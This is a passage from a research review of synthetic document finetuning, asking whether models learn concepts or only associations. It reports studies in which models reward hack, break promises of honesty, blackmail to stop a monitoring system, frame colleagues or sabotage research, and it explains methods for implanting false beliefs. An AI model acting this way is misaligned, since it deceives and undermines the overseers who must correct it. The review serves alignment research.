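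The remaining 0.35 does not require the model to use geography either. "Rome" and "Italy" have similar representations, so whatever makes "Female" more likely after one tends to do the same after the other. A harder test would describe teachers in Italy as mostly women and teachers in Switzerland as mostly men, then ask for a teacher from Lugano, an Italian-speaking Swiss city. Similarity would push the answer at least partly toward a woman, while knowing where Lugano is would push it toward a man.

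The version whose descriptions mentioned only a country's largest cities, and whose test named the country, gives weak evidence for similarity. As Meinke and Evans concede, what holds for the cities need not hold for the country, whereas a claim about nearly all teachers in a country should normally cover its capital. Yet Llama's predictions shifted at least as much on the weaker inference, from cities to country (0.45 nats against 0.35). Similarity would predict this because it works equally well in both directions, but GPT-3's predictions shifted more on the stronger inference.

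Three weather experiments in the paper's appendix gave mixed results. In the first, GPT-3 saw reports that grew rainier from January to October, along with descriptions calling November rainy and December sunny, or the reverse. Half of the descriptions affirmed a kind of weather and half denied one. The effect was 0.34 nats, with a margin of 0.17. In the second experiment, rainy and sunny months alternated in the reports, and the effect was 0.33 nats. In the third, rainy and sunny years alternated, and the effect was −0.01 nats, with a margin of 0.22.

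In the last case, the models continued the alternation into years they had not seen, which they failed to do with months. The teacher experiment suggests that descriptions can matter even when demonstrations do not leave the answer open, because the models there had also extended the pattern to new countries and the descriptions still influenced them. The null result with years comes from only four runs, so there may also be a small effect that they did not detect.

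### Always and never

A more recent experiment reversed descriptions on a far larger scale. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents was based on the claim that Claude will always reward hack when it can, and the other on the claim that it never will. Neither set contained demonstrations, and words connected with reward hacking were about equally common in both.

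The researchers then gave the models tasks that encouraged cheating and let them write notes before answering. They measured how often the answers were reward hacks and how often the notes contained reasoning about how to get a high reward. The table covers the largest model in an internal series and a base version of Claude Haiku.

| Model and measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
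|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, reward hacks | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacks | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest, reward-seeking notes | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking notes | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reward hacking went up after training on the "always" documents and down after training on the "never" documents, as expected if the models had learned the claims. A bare association between Claude and reward hacking would have raised it both times. However, the "always" documents did not raise the rate in the second-largest model of the series, and the "never" documents did not lower it in the smallest, which often strayed from the task anyway.

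The notes behaved differently, since reward-seeking became more common after either set. Splitting each change into two parts makes the contrast clearer. If "always" documents change the log-odds of a behavior by A and "never" documents change them by N, then:

shared part = (A + N) / 2

directional part = (A − N) / 2

The directional part is what the direction-adjusted effect measures. For reward hacks in the largest model, A is 0.71 and N is −0.31, so the shared part is 0.20 and the directional part is 0.51. For the same model's notes, A is 2.75 and N is 1.50, so the shared part is 2.13 and the directional part is 0.63. Most of the change in the notes therefore did not depend on which claim the documents made.

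Word association alone could explain this shared part, but so could a claim in the "never" documents that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. Hu and colleagues believe that this claim taught the models to think about reward. If so, the notes reflect something those documents affirmed. The reversed set in such a test should therefore not contain side claims that favor the original behavior.

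To make sure the models were not just acting on what they had recalled in their notes, Hu and colleagues also asked political questions that the models had to answer immediately, without writing notes first. After some but not all kinds of further training, "always" documents still made models more likely to agree with the user's politics, and "never" documents made them less likely to.

Strictly, this is a reversal and not a negation, because the "never" documents also described what Claude does instead, which is fulfill the user's intent. A model could have learned that positive claim and ignored every "never".

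### Documents that deny their own content

The nearest evidence on explicit denial comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about invented facts. In one version, every document opened with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the warning also summarized exactly which claims were false.

The warnings weakened belief only in egregious facts, which strongly contradict a model's existing knowledge, and made little or no difference for more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which called each text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", was no more effective. Training on the documents still mostly taught the models the claims, even though the models easily identified the warning and called the contents false when asked in a prompt whether the documents were trustworthy.

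Bare concept association predicts this result, which resembles the effect of the false definitions in the alias tests. A simple account of training also predicts it. The warning appears once, followed by hundreds of words written as if the claim were true. Training rewards the model for predicting those words, and remembering that the claim is false would barely help it do so.

A model that ignores a label at the top of a document might still learn a denial within a sentence, because a word like "never" changes which words are likely to come next. But models do not seem to learn such denials reliably. In its review of earlier work, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* notes that models can learn implanted knowledge incorrectly when the documents contain negations.

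Slocum and colleagues found one way to train a model on false claims without making it believe them. They replaced the documents with chats, each opening with an instruction to pretend that a list of false facts was true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it did not believe the facts. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document only partly prevented belief.

Their explanation is that pretending directs the training into a role-playing part of the model and leaves its ordinary beliefs unchanged. Alternatively, a chat model may follow instructions so well that it could already predict the replies from the instruction, which left little for training to change. Either way, the model learned the claim as something to say under certain conditions. For Pangolin, the corresponding risk is that a model trained on denials in one format will follow them only in that format.

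### Changing one part of a claim

Reversal changes a whole claim at once, whereas *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) varied two parts of a claim separately. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, including 24 who were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

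The researchers trained small models on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 for those trained on neutral text. The count for models trained on the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across the three training runs.

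They then wrote passages that combined either number, 24 or 183, with either wording, "charged" or "arrested for arson".

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 arrested | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 arrested | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

All four sets of passages link the bushfires with people suspected of lighting them. If the model had only a loose association between bushfires and arson, it should have mentioned arrests after any of the sets. It never did after the "charged" passages, which counts against bare concept association in this case.

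This result is not evidence against surface association, because the models asserted arrests only if they had read the phrase. The corrected posts also stated what was true without denying what was false. The stricter test needs passages that keep the phrase but change the claim, such as "nobody has shown that 183 people were arrested for arson."

### One preference, two reasons

Li and colleagues showed that identical examples can lead to different values. One of their experiments varied only the reason that documents gave for preferring cream cheese. One set of documents tied the preference to affordability, and the other tied it to America. After training on the same examples of preferring cream cheese, models given the first set favored affordable things, while models given the second favored American things.

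But a model that has just read thousands of documents about an AI that values America might become more pro-American without any help from the cheese. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reproduced the experiment on six models and added the controls needed to check this, namely models with no documents and models with no cheese examples. If T is how strongly a model favors the value in question, the test is whether this sum is above zero:

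T(documents, examples) − T(no documents, examples) − T(documents, no examples) + T(neither)

A positive result means the documents and examples have a larger effect together than separately, as expected if the model treats the examples as evidence of the value.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
| Gemma | **+0.115** | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
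| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

The six results in bold are clearly above zero, Gemma's result for America is marginal, and the other five could be due to chance. Llama combined the documents with the examples for America but not for affordability, while Nemo did the reverse. Three of the models trained on the America documents were more pro-American without the cheese examples than with them. The spillover from the documents was easier to find than any connection with the cheese. Each figure comes from one training run, and the reproduction had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, so some of the failures may not be due to the original method.

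Even a clear positive result would not rule out mere association between the concepts. If the documents link cream cheese with America, training a model to like cream cheese could also make it like America, just as models can associate traits that have no causal connection. A third set of documents could mention the two concepts together just as often, but describe a model that likes cream cheese *although* it is American. A model that had learned only the association should still become more pro-American when trained on the cheese examples, but one that had learned the reason should not.

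### Documents against demonstrations

The main experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, in which models had to assign crews to trading voyages, also compared two opposing sets of documents. One set described dispatchers who follow the Charter, a list of fairness rules with no mention of cost, and the other described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. To keep the sets comparable, the researchers had a language model plan each document's title, audience and summary without showing it the Charter or the cheapest-crew rule. They then had each document written in two versions, one for each set.

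The models then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which both rules chose the same crew. In tests where the rules disagreed, the profit documents worked about as well as the Charter ones, and models trained on them chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. These effects were far larger than in the teacher experiment, probably in part because the examples did not favor either rule. But the documents also included worked cases, so some of the effect may come from those demonstrations.

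Replacing 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the other rule cut Charter choices from 90% to 13% in the Charter models and profit choices to 46% in the other group. The Charter models had previously kept choosing the Charter's crew even as the researchers raised its price, but after the change they chose it less often as the price rose.

The same paper repeated a related test from Li and colleagues, in which models acting on their own have opportunities to do harm. The documents and examples promoted good conduct, except for some examples that the researchers replaced with bad ones. The rates below are for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights.

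| Share of bad examples | Harmful actions, with documents | Harmful actions, without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents helped at both levels but did not make the model more resistant to bad examples, which raised its rate by 25 percentage points with the documents and by 21 without them. At 20% bad examples, the model with documents reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. One of Li and colleagues' graphs suggests much greater resistance, but the rate in that graph starts at about 50%, compared with 3% for their released model, so it had little room to rise.

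The change in the Charter models was not apparent in conversation. The group with 164 contrary examples still recited the Charter's rules and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit about as often as the group without those examples.

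## Tests in situations the descriptions never mention

A model can answer questions about its training descriptions well and still fail to apply them in other situations. Someone who knows that Pangolin answers in German would also expect its error messages to be in German, and would advise its maker to hire a proofreader who reads German. Both conclusions follow from that fact, even if no description mentions error messages or proofreaders. An experimenter can therefore test for a concept by choosing situations the training text never covered and writing down beforehand what the concept implies in each.

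### Choosing the situations

| Kind of situation | Example | What a concept of Pangolin predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A new task where the concept applies | Pangolin has to write an error message for a jammed printer | A message in German |
| A question several inferences away | Pangolin's maker asks whom to hire to check its replies | Someone who reads German |
| A similar situation where the concept does not apply | A child asks the model what pangolins eat | Ants, in English |
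| Behavior after further training | The model practices sums as Pangolin, answering only in digits, then gets a question about the weather | A reply in German |

A situation is informative only if the model would have behaved differently without the descriptions. Slocum and colleagues wrote false versions of some news events that happened after their model's training data ended, and the model often favored the false version even before it was trained on the descriptions. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were surprising, so a world without them looked more plausible.

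The situation also has to be missing from the training text, which is hard to guarantee in synthetic document finetuning. Slocum and colleagues began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, including some of its consequences. A language model then generated a list of document types, ideas for each type, and the documents. Among 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F, a few could easily discuss oven maintenance, which is also the subject of a test question. The experimenter should search the documents for each test situation and drop any situation that appears in them.

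If a language model writes both the documents and the tests, the two may also share its quirks. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a 2026 post by researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the researchers' synthetic documents.

How far a question is from the description also needs checking, because the test's name can exaggerate the distance. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use the invented fact that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. In one of their Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations in several steps, the model has to say how many meters above sea level Canada's capital is. That takes a single step from the fact. Asking how long to boil an egg there would take more steps, since the model would have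 to infer the altitude from the mountains, and the boiling point of water from the altitude.

Finally, the experimenter has to decide how to count vague answers. Slocum and colleagues leave them out, while other researchers count them as failures. If 10 of 40 answers fit the false fact, 5 fit the true one and 25 are vague, the first method gives a score of 67% and the second 25%.

### Situations where nothing should change

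A model that answered everyone in German would pass the first two kinds of test. It would write German error messages as Pangolin because it wrote German error messages as anybody. Only the third kind of situation, which resembles the others but falls outside the concept, can exclude such a global shift. A simple score combines the two:

selectivity = change where the concept applies − change where it does not

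Each change is the difference between the trained model and a comparison model. Suppose the use of German rises from 0% to 60% in Pangolin's replies and from 0% to 50% in answers about the animal. The selectivity is 10 points, so most of the apparent success is not specific to the chatbot.

Slocum and colleagues ran a test of this kind with an invented history in which Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support. They asked how US regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, then what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and then for help with the committee and voting scenes in a novel about a drug salesperson. The last request has no real connection with Relyvrio, but it contains words, such as "committee" and "voting", that might lead the model to mention it. The researchers added web pages and tags to prevent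 such slips, but finetuned models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

The precautions that keep a fact out of irrelevant answers can also keep it out of relevant ones. The Apollo researchers often found that a model could recall an implanted fact when asked but did not act on it in their tests. To fix this, they dropped the tag and sometimes the web pages, and wrote documents closer to the subject of the test. Their most effective change was to put prompts from the test itself at the start of the training documents. These changes suited their purpose, which was to get models to act on false information, but they make the test unsuitable for detecting a concept. Dropping the tag and the web pages makes the fact more likely to come up everywhere, and the other two changes mean that the test situation is no longer new to the model.

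Training on documents about one subject can change how a model responds to unrelated subjects. Sutradhar and Roger measured how well models tell real things from invented ones, such as the nonexistent Ondari River. Their score is the average probability of calling a real thing real, minus the average probability of calling an invented thing real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact scored lower than the original model. Some of a model's apparent belief in an implanted fact could therefore come from being more willing to accept made-up things in general. An experimenter can check this by asking about false facts that were not in the training text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues also found, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), that finetuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations toward that subject.

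Models trained on neighboring concepts can also provide the control. When Wu and colleagues tested their models on unrelated tasks, those trained to express worthlessness were less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to express worth. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four of the five sets of models, compared with 3.9 to 7.9 points for the other pairs of beliefs. But training on any negative belief changed confidence, trust and giving up on hard problems. If the researchers had trained models only to express worthlessness, they could have attributed all of these changes to that belief in particular.

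Another solution is to train two models on opposite descriptions and give both the same new task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in its reinforcement learning. In one set of documents, the grader that scores the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

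| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both figures for the early version were well below its rate before it read any documents. The researchers suspect that all the documents made honesty more prominent, however they described the grader. An experiment with only the first set would have suggested that believing the grader rewards finishing makes the early model more honest. The general push toward honesty affects both sets, so the 16-point difference between them shows that this belief makes the model less honest.

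### Twenty-four false facts

The largest set of behavioral tests comes from Slocum and colleagues, who implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one per model. The facts fell into four groups according to how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Group | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
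| Events before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Three kinds of test measured whether the models used these facts. In downstream tasks, a model did a job that the fact affects, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. Questions about causal implications asked about a consequence of the fact, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs, without mentioning the fact itself. For a Fermi estimate, the model might estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one.

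The researchers compared synthetic document finetuning with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters particular weights so that a subject such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to a new answer.

Finetuning and prompting both produced high scores on all three kinds of test, except on egregious facts in downstream tasks. Direct editing did poorly throughout. The prompted model had the claim in its prompt, so its results serve as a ceiling, much like those of the prompted instructions in the Pangolin experiment. The finetuned models came close to that ceiling without the claim in the prompt, although writing code for an oven is very different from the articles and textbooks they had trained on. Some facts also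 affected answers on distant topics. For example, the false law of gravity changed one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Direct editing often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, as we would expect from a surface association. But some of this failure may come from preparing the stories for AlphaEdit. It handles short statements, so the researchers had to cut each story into single sentences, which they found hard to keep both brief and clear.

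Less plausible facts were harder to implant. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions explained around 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures.

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were just paraphrases of the original story. More variety barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in new situations. They conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with its other knowledge. But a more varied set also covers more situations, so fewer of the tests are really new. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove every document close to a test situation and compare varied and repetitive sets again.

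A model that has learned only a concept association could also pass many of these tests. A link between cakes and 450°F is enough for it to write a cake recipe with the wrong temperature. A stricter test would be to ask which oven setting is too hot for a cake. A model with only the link might still answer 450°F, while one that had learned the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F should name a higher temperature.

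### Holding on to a claim and using it

Slocum and colleagues also challenged the implanted facts. They told models that their training had included something false and told them to reason from first principles. They asked models to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact, and they had another language model argue against the fact for four turns. The finetuned models mostly continued to affirm the implanted facts, again except for some of the egregious ones, while prompted models often abandoned them.

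These tests measure how firmly a model holds a claim, not whether it acts on a concept. A model could win every debate by repeating "450°F" whatever its opponent argued. Another could understand the false fact very well and still concede at the first objection. In Slocum and colleagues' results, the prompted models used the facts widely but dropped them under pressure. The model that had learned the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but also identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text.

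Sutradhar and Roger found a similar split with a different method. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with each document preceded by a special prompt containing its fact. They wanted the model to treat any new fact placed in that prompt as its own knowledge. For three of the four groups of facts, the model used new facts in causal questions and Fermi estimates nearly as often as models finetuned on those particular facts. When a user told it twice that it was wrong, it backed down more often than the finetuned models did.

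Extra reasoning made little difference to how firmly a model held its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had another finetuned model, Qwen3-32B, write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before answering. It changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that training has never rewarded models for questioning their beliefs, in which case long reasoning is a weak challenge to those beliefs.

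### Documents in praise of reward hacking

The hardest test so far of an implanted belief is how it affects what the model learns next. Models that learn reward hacking can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Inoculation prompting often prevents this by describing cheating as acceptable in the training prompt, so that the model learns to cheat without getting worse in other respects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether training the model on documents beforehand could have the same effect.

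Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. One was a fictional magazine article from 2035 about how the industry had come to embrace reward hacking. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. A prompt described two ways to cheat, by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code.

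Before this second stage, the model passed every test of belief. Compared with the original model, it described reward hacking more favorably, used the idea more often in related tasks and defended it more often when challenged. It also judged the cheating answers it was later trained on more favorably. Most of these tests had 40 questions and closely followed those of Slocum and colleagues.

After reinforcement learning, the models cheated almost every time, with or without the documents. Jose and Stastny then scored the models' misbehavior on ten measures. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, one from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and one from a scenario where it could frame a colleague. Average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for the four runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 for the five without. Higher scores are worse,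 so the documents had the opposite of their intended effect. There are 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four, which gives p = 1/126, or 0.008.

Part of the gap was there before reinforcement learning. The documents alone had raised the score in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons the researchers cannot fully explain. Leaving out that scenario gives a fairer view of what the later training did:

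| Training before reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents in praise of reward hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was four times as large with the documents. When the researchers repeated the training with the loopholes closed, the model trained on the documents reached only 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to cheat. The difference between the cheating models was still significant on this measure (p = 0.016).

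### A new association works

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents at this scale can affect what a model learns later. They trained the same model on about 19,000 documents claiming that AIs which hack rewards also tend toward consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. They then taught it to cheat in the same way. It gave many more consequentialist answers to moral questions than before. Neither the documents nor the training to cheat had this effect alone.

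Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but struggle to override an old one. Pretraining has presumably taught the model that cheating goes with other bad behavior, and the documents add only a few hundred million tokens to the trillions used in pretraining. It seems easier to change what the model says about reward hacking than what it associates with reward hacking. Li and colleagues had also used documents to steer later learning, but they linked traits that had no strong prior connection.

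Concept association alone could explain both experiments more simply. Documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism would strengthen that association, so learning one would bring out the other. Documents arguing that reward hacking is *not* misaligned mention reward hacking and misalignment together thousands of times, so they would strengthen the association between those two as well. Jose and Stastny suspect something like this. If so, the positive control shows that documents can affect later learning, but it is not evidence that the model understood them. A third set of documents could test this by using the same words to condemn reward hacking. If it made the cheating models about equally bad, the documents' claim about reward hacking would hardly matter.

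The model might also have understood the documents and concluded from its own behavior that it was the bad kind of AI. In the published example, good AI systems report the loopholes they find, which the article contrasts with exploiting them silently. During reinforcement learning, the model earned its reward by exploiting loopholes and reported none of them. Its more lenient judgments of its own cheating are evidence against this explanation, but it made them before it had learned to cheat.

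Jose and Stastny tested one model in one training environment, and they point out that a developer might use far more documents or more specific ones. The division into new and old associations is also rough, since their first set of documents was meant to create a new link between reward hacking and helpfulness as well as break an old one. Diluting the documents with more web pages did not help. Still, the experiment shows that passing a wide range of belief tests does not let us predict how a model will generalize from its next round of training.

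### Good and bad AIs, far from the documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) measured how the effect of training documents changes as test situations become less like those the documents describe. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions and another on 230,000 about AIs choosing bad ones. A third copy received neither set. The documents came from Tice and colleagues, whose models had made far fewer bad choices after training on documents about well-behaved AIs. The researchers then trained all three copies in reasoning, mathematics and coding, without safety training.

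| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions behind the documents | Best with good AIs, worst with bad AIs |
| Multiple-choice questions from a safety textbook | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Good and bad documents about equal on five, both at or above no documents on all seven |
| Tests of acting with tools | No significant difference on average |

The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues reported, even on the nearest questions. Only two chat tests showed a difference between the copies, and the copy trained on the good documents did better on one but worse on the other.

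In the chat tests, training on documents about AIs that lie or sabotage seems to have improved the model's conduct about as much as training on documents about AIs that refuse to. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets made the subject of good conduct more prominent. If the experiment had compared only the documents about good conduct with no documents, some of the chat results would have looked like a success.

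The researchers call the experiments preliminary and suggest that more documents, or different kinds, might work better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report a more hopeful result from training on documents about compassion for animals. Their model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% after an equivalent amount of training on instructions and answers. It also showed more concern for humans, and the effect lasted better through later finetuning. The model may have learned a general concept of compassion, but a shift toward warm answers would produce the same results. A look-alike test could check for such a shift by using a request that doesn't call for compassion, such as one for help throwing away a broken toaster.

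### Teaching reasons

Anthropic found that training on demonstrations reduced misconduct more when the demonstrations included reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude models would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when this served their goals. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations in which an AI resists very similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the demonstrations also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%.

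A set of chats with 3 million tokens, instead of 85 million, did equally well. In these chats, a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model never sees an AI tempted to do wrong, so it is unlikely to be copying a refusal from training. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct stayed at 19% when Claude did not rewrite its answers to fit its constitution. The model trained on advice also did better on a broad automated assessment than the models trained on near-copies of the test.

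These chats are still demonstrations, though they demonstrate giving advice rather than resisting temptation. Closer evidence on declarative training comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who combined documents about the constitution with stories about admirable AIs. Together they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with that kind of dilemma. But a general shift toward good behavior could explain the result, because the stories show AIs behaving well and the researchers do not know whether their particular content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

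The researchers also found that models which recalled the constitution better gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. They take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the text and not just memorized it. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve all three scores without one causing another.

The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effects in OpenAI's experiment. The kind of later training may be part of the reason:

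| Experiment | What the later training rewarded | What became of the documents' effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Harmless behavior | It lasted |
| OpenAI | Correct reasoning, mathematics and code | Good and bad documents differed little, except near the training text |
| Jose and Stastny | Passing the coding tests, which required cheating | The model became worse than without documents |

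The experiments also differ in their models, documents and tests, so this pattern is only suggestive. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

They also report a gap that better training examples did not close. Models trained on the documents answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. For a model that is supposed to be Claude, "you" is in effect another name for Claude, so the different answers show that training had tied the descriptions more firmly to the name than to the model itself.

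## Reading the concept from the model's internal states

A model's replies alone often don't show what it has learned. A model can fail an alias test even though it has a concept of Pangolin, or pass it by chaining word associations. Researchers therefore also look for the concept in the model's activations, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from them.

### Building a probe

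A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for examples with the property and low for the rest. In the Pangolin experiment, the property could be that the next reply should be in German. An experimenter would proceed as follows:

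1. Write prompts that call for a German reply but mention no chatbot, such as a request to answer a customer from Hamburg in her own language. Write others that call for English or French. Some of these should contain the word "German", such as "Explain German election law in English", so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting the word.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Once the model has written "Es ist", a probe could pick up the German from the text.
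3. Fit the probe on most of the prompts, check it on the others, and then freeze it.
4. Apply the frozen probe to the finetuned model's activations on prompts that contain only an alias, such as a question for Latent's assistant.

The prompts in the last step mention neither Pangolin nor German. A probe fitted on them could have learned to recognize the word "Latent". The frozen probe can respond only to something that the model's internal states for these prompts share with its states for ordinary requests for German.

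### Controls for the probe

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it has memorized. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this memorization with random labels. They trained probes to tell the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, so that "cat" might always have label 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

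| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies, shown in the last column, selectivity. (This is different from the selectivity of a behavior, which compares two kinds of situation rather than two sets of labels.) According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers cannot tell whether a probe with low selectivity used the property or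 something irrelevant.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes each word easier to identify.

Random labels are an imperfect baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" always has the same label in the control task, while in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. Memorizing words therefore works better on the random labels than on the real ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes learned the random labels much less well from a language model with random weights than from a trained one, so accuracy on the control task depends partly on the language model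 as well as on the probe's ability to memorize.

Shuffling the labels in a way that preserves a suspected shortcut can be more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate activations leading to success on a question from those leading to failure. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, so control probes trained on the shuffled labels could still use that shortcut. The real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. If the German prompts in a Pangolin experiment were longer than the others, an experimenter could shuffle labels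 among prompts of equal length.

Holding out whole subjects guards more directly against memorization. If every prompt about Hamburg is in the fitting set and every prompt about Vienna is in the test set, memorizing "Hamburg" does not improve the probe's test accuracy.

The experimenter also needs to apply the same probe to a comparison model. Finetuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations toward that subject, and the probe might respond to this bias. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias. The comparison model from the alias test is trained on the same descriptions of Pangolin, but with Latent as the maker of a different chatbot, so it should have much the same bias toward German. If the probe's score for Latent's assistant is equally high in both models, the score is not evidence that the model being tested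 has connected Latent with Pangolin.

Finetuning may also change how a model represents German, so a probe fitted on the original model could miss it. Refitting the probe on each model, with the same unrelated prompts, would show whether this had happened.

### Truth probes on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues used probes to test whether a model represents an implanted falsehood the way it represents a true statement. They trained the probes on activations at layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 multiple-choice items. Each item described something real, such as a Colombian airline, and gave either the right or the wrong category as the answer. The probes learned to separate right answers from wrong ones and also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

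The researchers then applied the probes to questions about the implanted facts. Each question had one answer that fit the false fact and one that fit the true fact. They counted a question as showing belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Two independent random guesses would meet this standard about 25% of the time.

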